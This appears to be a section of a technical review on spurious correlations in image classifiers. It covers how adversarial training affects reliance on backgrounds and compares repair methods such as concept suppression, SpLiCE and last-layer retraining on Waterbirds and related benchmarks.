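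Training for robustness helped most clearly on ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions. Among networks trained without extra data, the most accurate on these images, at 57.8%, was trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarial pictures to the ordinary ones. Renditions change fine texture but often keep an object's outline, so a network that has learned to ignore weak detail may have an advantage.

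Backgrounds are a harder test for these networks. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with ℓ2 limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits. On ImageNet-C, which leaves the link between object and background intact, networks kept roughly the same share of their clean accuracy with or without adversarial training. Similarly, in Dapello and colleagues' results, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 51% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures and the adversarially trained one kept 52%.

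On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had lower clean accuracy, and less accurate networks often keep a smaller share under shift even without adversarial training. For example, if ordinary networks with 90% clean accuracy scored 80% on shifted pictures and those with 80% clean accuracy scored 68%, the first group would keep 89% of its accuracy (80 ÷ 90) and the second 85% (68 ÷ 80). ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, as well as their backgrounds.

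Other tests by Moayeri and colleagues changed only the background. In ImageNet-9, a program pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from other pictures of the same class or from random classes. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds shows how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger drop than ordinary networks. The drop was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training.

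For Waterbirds, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger performance gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one than ordinary networks did.

### Why resisting attacks can mean using the background

Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has some stable features and some spurious ones. They prove that its loss under attack is

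c₂ × E + (c₁ × √E + ε × ‖θ‖)²

where E is the ordinary squared error, ε is the size of the attack, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers (about 0.80 and 0.36). ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the summed squares, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute values. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights as well as a small error.

Suppose shape and grass each give +1 for nearly every cow in training and −1 for nearly every camel. A classifier could use shape alone, with weights of 1 and 0, or both cues, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The scores are the same whenever the cues agree. The most an ℓ2 attack can change the score is proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for shape alone and about 0.71 for both cues, so adversarial training favours using both. A cow on a beach then gets a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the classifier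 can't tell whether it is a cow or a camel.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, both sets of weights have size 1, so putting some of the weight on grass doesn't help. But if grass gave +2 and −2, a weight of 0.5 on grass alone would produce the same scores with weights half the size. This agrees with the experiments, in which ℓ2 training increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than ℓ∞ training did.

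A spurious cue can even improve accuracy under attack, as long as it still predicts the class. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green and varied how strongly the colour was linked to the class. When the test pictures had the same link as the training pictures, networks trained with a stronger link were more accurate under attack. Such a test would make a network look robust even though it had learned to depend on the tint.

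### If interpretability and robustness share a cause

If adversarial training makes networks both more resistant to attack and easier to interpret, the two properties will tend to occur together in published networks even if neither causes the other. This correlation would not show that making filters more interpretable, for example by tying each one to one part of an object, makes a network harder to attack.

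The main claim would be stronger if the shared cause were superposition. If overlapping features make units hard to interpret and also help attackers, then separating the features inside a network should improve both interpretability and robustness. Attaching a sparse autoencoder would not be enough, because it describes the layer more clearly but does not remove the overlaps. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether anyone can reduce overlap in a network of fixed size and improve its robustness while keeping its accuracy on the task.

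Even if reducing the overlap between features protected a classifier from attacks, it might not make the classifier robust to unseen conditions. Separating the grass feature from other features would stop an attacker from activating it through those features, but the classifier could still use real grass as evidence of a cow. Any experiment that reduces overlap therefore needs to measure accuracy on images with changed backgrounds as well as under PGD attacks.

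## Can people use interpretable features to remove cues that fail?

Interpretable features may help a person repair a classifier even if they don't make it robust by themselves. Someone who finds the feature that responds to grass can switch it off, as in the cow example. In a 2026 experiment, suppressing background concepts raised a network's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%. But methods that don't require anyone to understand a feature have reached more than 90% accuracy on the worst-performing group, usually with background labels.

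### Repairing one mistake

Using interpretable features to repair a classifier takes four steps. Someone finds the features that drive its decisions, judges which respond to unreliable cues, suppresses those features or retrains the classifier without them, and measures accuracy on the worst-performing group.

Take a Waterbirds picture of a gull pasted onto a bamboo forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird over land, while 3,498 show a landbird over land, so an ordinary network may well call the gull a landbird. Suppose its last layer adds up four features, and a positive total means "waterbird":

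| Feature | Response | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| webbed feet | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| hooked bill | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| bamboo | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| forest | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The total is −0.7, so the network predicts "landbird". A person who reads the names will recognise bamboo and forest as background. Setting those two features to zero raises the total to 1.6 and makes the prediction correct. Pruning unstable concepts helped concept models on corrupted pictures, but it would not necessarily remove "bamboo", because a network can detect bamboo reliably.

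Correcting one gull does not show that an edit repaired the network. An edit that made the network more likely to label any picture "waterbird" would also correct the gull, but it would misclassify more landbirds. The final step therefore needs to test the edit on all four combinations of bird and background.

People can also look for unreliable cues without named features. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) study vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into square patches and process them together. They remove one patch at a time and measure how far the network's confidence in the right class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside a box around the object by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. This method locates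 a cue, but somebody has to supply the boxes and work out what the cue is.

### Suppressing concepts throughout a network

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) edited concepts in many layers of CLIP's image network, a vision transformer. A linear probe on the last layer separated waterbirds from landbirds.

To find the concepts, they trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a processing step from its input instead of rebuilding a layer's activity. Features from earlier layers also contribute to the prediction:

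features in layer l = φ(Wₗ × input of layer l)

predicted output of layer l = sum over layers k up to l of (Vₖₗ × features in layer k)

W and V are learned weights, and φ sets weak responses to zero. For a given picture, the strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by how much each unit of that activity would change the second. The most influential features and links form a concept circuit. For a picture of a school bus, the circuit led from colours and grids through wheels and windows to "school bus".

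For Waterbirds, the team extracted one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. It kept the concepts that appeared in both, assuming that these describe birds, and suppressed the rest by holding them at their average activity. For example, if one circuit contained "wing", "beak" and "bamboo" and the other contained "wing", "beak" and "waves", the method would suppress "bamboo" and "waves". This doesn't require anyone to read the concept names, so the experiment tests whether separate features help with repairs, not whether it helps for a person to understand them.

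These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Concepts suppressed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 48 |
| Concept circuits | 95 | 71 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK version | 97 | 56 |
| SpLiCE | 97 | 60 |
| Random concepts | 100 | 22 |

Concept circuits raised accuracy on waterbirds over land by 23 percentage points, which the paper reports as 23%. The relative increase was 48%. The paper's headline figure of 11% is the lead over SpLiCE, also in percentage points. Accuracy rose by 5 points with the basic sparse autoencoder and by 8 points with the BatchTopK version. Both used the same dictionary size, sparsity and selection rule as the transcoder, so the transcoder's features probably account for its larger gain.

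As a control, the team suppressed the same number of highly active concepts, chosen at random. Accuracy on waterbirds over land fell to 22%, so suppressing arbitrary active concepts does not help. Accuracy on landbirds over land rose to 100%, which suggests that the random edit made the classifier more likely to predict "landbird".

The concept circuits may have biased the classifier in the opposite direction, toward "waterbird". Accuracy rose for waterbirds and fell slightly for landbirds, as it would if the classifier answered "waterbird" more often. Accuracy on landbirds over water would reveal such a bias, but Chen and colleagues report only the two groups on land. The 71% is therefore the accuracy on the group they treat as the worst, and another group could be worse after the edit.

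The selection rule could also suppress useful concepts. About 85% of the training pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, and 98% of those with land backgrounds show landbirds. If the circuits came from pictures in these proportions, "webbed feet" might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would treat it as background. Building each circuit from equal numbers of waterbird and landbird pictures would reduce this risk.

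The team also tried to identify spurious cues automatically by looking for concepts that strongly influence a class but are rarely active in pictures of it. In a network trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. The rule would probably miss grass as a spurious cue for cows, because it classifies an influential concept as causal if the concept often appears with the class.

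### Editing only the last layer

SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describes CLIP's final embedding in words. Its vocabulary has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of web pictures. For each picture it looks for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

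‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights)

Here z is the picture's embedding and C holds the embeddings of the words, after an adjustment for the different average positions of picture and text embeddings. The second term favours using few words, and the paper's settings gave 5 to 20 words per picture. To remove a cue, a person sets the weight of its word to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the other words.

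Bhalla and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces by removing the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear". The edit mostly affected its target. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

Removing hand-picked words for land backgrounds, such as "bamboo" and "forest", improved SpLiCE by 12 points on Waterbirds. It may have gained less than the concept circuits because earlier layers had already mixed the background into the description of the bird. If a forest makes the network encode a gull partly as a thrush, deleting "forest" at the end leaves "thrush" in place. But the two methods also removed different concepts, so a better list of words might have closed some of the gap.

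Another edit to CLIP's final embedding also worked well. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) learned concepts from the embeddings and used text descriptions to identify the spurious ones. Removing background concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% when CLIP matched pictures to class names. On iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to only 18.8%.

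### Retraining the last layer on balanced pictures

A simpler repair leaves the features alone and changes their weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network in the ordinary way. They then discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every group, where the background no longer predicts the bird. These are their results in per cent for a ResNet-50:

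| Data and last layer | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Waterbirds, retrained | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, original | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| CelebA, retrained | 88.3 | 91.3 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training pictures, where the spurious cue usually works. Giving up that cue therefore lowers the averages by about 4 points.

In the cow example, ordinary training gave grass a weight of 2.94. In a balanced set, grass predicts the label correctly only 50% of the time, so retraining on that set changes its weight to ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, while shape keeps its weight of 2.20. Retraining works equally well on the mixed units s + g and s − g, so it can remove the influence of grass even if nobody can name the units.

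This can succeed only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often the background matched the bird in training, and tested the networks on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Background matches bird in training | Usual test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
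| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row had no waterbirds over land in its training set, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. It had useful features for birds but gave the background too much weight. Pretraining the networks on ImageNet probably helped, but the researchers found similar results on other data sets without it. *HSFM* (2026) also starts from the view that failures often come from the decision rule and not from a lack of useful features.

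Retraining the last layer does not always work. In one artificial test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. A new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as possible if the digit matched the label in 99% of training pictures, but not reliably if the digit always matched. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also point out that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

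Retraining the last layer helps much less with noise and fog, because new weights can't recover information that the features have already lost. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network's last layer on ordinary photographs and versions of them with the textures replaced, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 39.8% to 40.7%. Training the whole network on the same pictures gave 45.7%.

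### Other repairs without named features

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, train the features and the classifier together. They average the embeddings in each group and compute two directions:

spurious direction = average over classes of |mean on one background − mean on the other|

core direction = average over backgrounds of |mean of one class − mean of the other|

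Suppose one unit gives +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another gives +1 for water and −1 for land. Waterbirds then average (1, 1) on water and (1, −1) on land, so the spurious direction is (0, 2). The core direction is (2, 0). The training loss penalises aligning the classifier's weights with the spurious direction and rewards aligning them with the core direction. It also includes a term for the error on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.2%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training.

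The method doesn't require anyone to name the units, but it may still work better when each unit carries a single feature. If one of the two units carried the sum of bird and background and the other carried the difference, both directions would be (2, 2), because the formulas ignore signs. The loss then couldn't distinguish the bird from the background unless training first separated the units.

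In *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply each unit's response by a mask value between 0 and 1, which a small network computes for each picture. The loss favours small mask values, penalises masked responses that depend on where a picture came from, and rewards those that depend on its class.

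In tests on natural shifts, the method raised accuracy on Camelyon17's tissue slides from 76.1% to 86.2% when combined with GroupDRO, which gives more weight in training to groups with high error. On iWildCam, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 33.1%. These gains may not all come from the masks, because the method also trains the network to ignore artificial changes of style.

Whitening, which requires no information about backgrounds, rescales a network's features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), it raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. The paper attributes this to the probe relying less on simple features. However, simple features are not always the spurious ones, and the change was not significant on a data set of sentences.

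### What information does each method need?

The table compares the methods by what they need besides class labels. The accuracies are percentages for the worst group on Waterbirds, except in the first two rows, where they are for waterbirds over land.

| Method | Extra information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept circuits | backgrounds of the pictures used to find the circuits | 48 | 71 |
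| SpLiCE | words for the unreliable cues | 48 | 60 |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels for a small balanced set | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Embedding regularisation | group labels for the training pictures | 69.1 | 91.2 |
| Channel sparsification | source of each training picture | not tested | not tested |

The gains in these rows aren't directly comparable, because the first two methods used CLIP and the next two used a ResNet-50. A fairer test would retrain the last layer of the same CLIP network that Chen and colleagues edited.

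SpLiCE needs the least information. Last-layer retraining requires labelled pictures of waterbirds over land, while a person using SpLiCE only needs to think of the word "forest". This is the strongest argument for using interpretable features to repair classifiers, since someone may know that a cue is unreliable long before anyone has collected enough pictures where it fails.

Newer networks may need less repair on Waterbirds. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, trained linear probes on DINOv2 without group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% for a small version and 92.8% for the largest. Retraining on balanced groups raised the largest version's worst-group accuracy to 96.4%. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test because its three networks, including DINOv2, did not seem to pick up the background cue.

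Rammohan and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need group labels. They found that small self-supervised transformers focus on the main object better than large ones, so they use a small network to choose two crops and a large one to classify them. This raised worst-group accuracy from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 64.6% on a harder test from Spawrious. But on a new set of eight kinds of animal, accuracy on the worst class fell from 75.9% to 70.8%. Cropping can discard useful evidence that lies outside the main object.

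### Finding biased concepts in a data set

Interpretable features can also reveal an unreliable cue before anyone trains a classifier. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activity and sorts the resulting concepts into target and context concepts for each class. Target concepts, such as a sea turtle's shell, help identify the class, and all others are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activity in that class is unusually high. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater.

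To identify target concepts, the method hides the part of the picture where a concept is active, then shows only that part:

alignment = ½ × (confidence in whole picture ÷ confidence without concept + confidence in concept alone ÷ confidence in whole picture)

Suppose CLIP's confidence in "sea turtle" is 0.30 for the whole picture, 0.15 without the shell and 0.24 for the shell alone. The shell scores ½ × (0.30/0.15 + 0.24/0.30) = 1.4. If the confidence is 0.28 without the beach and 0.06 for the beach alone, the beach scores ½ × (0.30/0.28 + 0.06/0.30) ≈ 0.64. Because the scores depend on CLIP's confidence, a cue that CLIP itself relies on heavily could be wrongly labeled a target.

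In a test with known biases, ConceptScope retrieved the ten test pictures that best matched each suspected cue. On Waterbirds, all ten contained the right background, but two earlier methods did equally well. On NICO++, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. Choi and Lim also found biases that nobody had annotated, such as an association between ice rinks and New York City. ConceptScope does not repair a classifier, but someone could use its results to decide which pictures to collect or which concepts to suppress.

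### Noticing unfamiliar pictures

A classifier could also flag unfamiliar pictures for review. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) attach autoencoders to several layers of a trained network and record the average feature activity for each class. For a new picture, they compute the cosine similarity between its features and the average for the predicted class, then average the result over layers. If a class averages (2, 1, 0) on three features, a picture with (2, 1, 0) scores 1 and a picture with (0, 1, 2) scores 0.2. They mark a picture as unfamiliar if its score is below a chosen threshold.

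They measured how often a familiar picture scores higher than an unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 50%. With a vision transformer, their method averaged 92.4% over eight sets of unfamiliar content, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. With a ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit may come from using several layers, since one of the other methods also improved when it used activity from intermediate layers, with or without autoencoders.

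A language model labelled the features, and familiar pictures more often activated features whose labels fitted the picture. The score doesn't use these labels, and it might miss mistakes caused by spurious cues. If sand makes a classifier call a cow a camel, the method compares the picture with the average camel, which also has sand around it.

### Cues that nobody recognises

People who edit named features can remove a cue only if they recognise it as unreliable. This is easy in Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately added the background cue, and it is sometimes possible in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that detected pneumonia partly from metal tokens specific to each hospital. A radiologist who saw a feature for those tokens would know to remove it.

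Other cues have no obvious name. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked language models what the images on which better classifiers did worse had in common, they got no consistent answer. A cue's reliability can also depend on the setting. A bird feeder is reasonable evidence for a hummingbird in a garden but not in a rainforest, so anyone removing cues has to know where people will use the classifier.

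Balancing data has a similar limit, because it removes only the links people knew to balance. Rammohan and colleagues built a dataset of eight animals in which the test pictures for each class show only contexts absent from its training pictures. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-class accuracy from 63.2% to 72.0% for the smallest DINOv2 network, but only from 75.9% to 76.6% for the largest.
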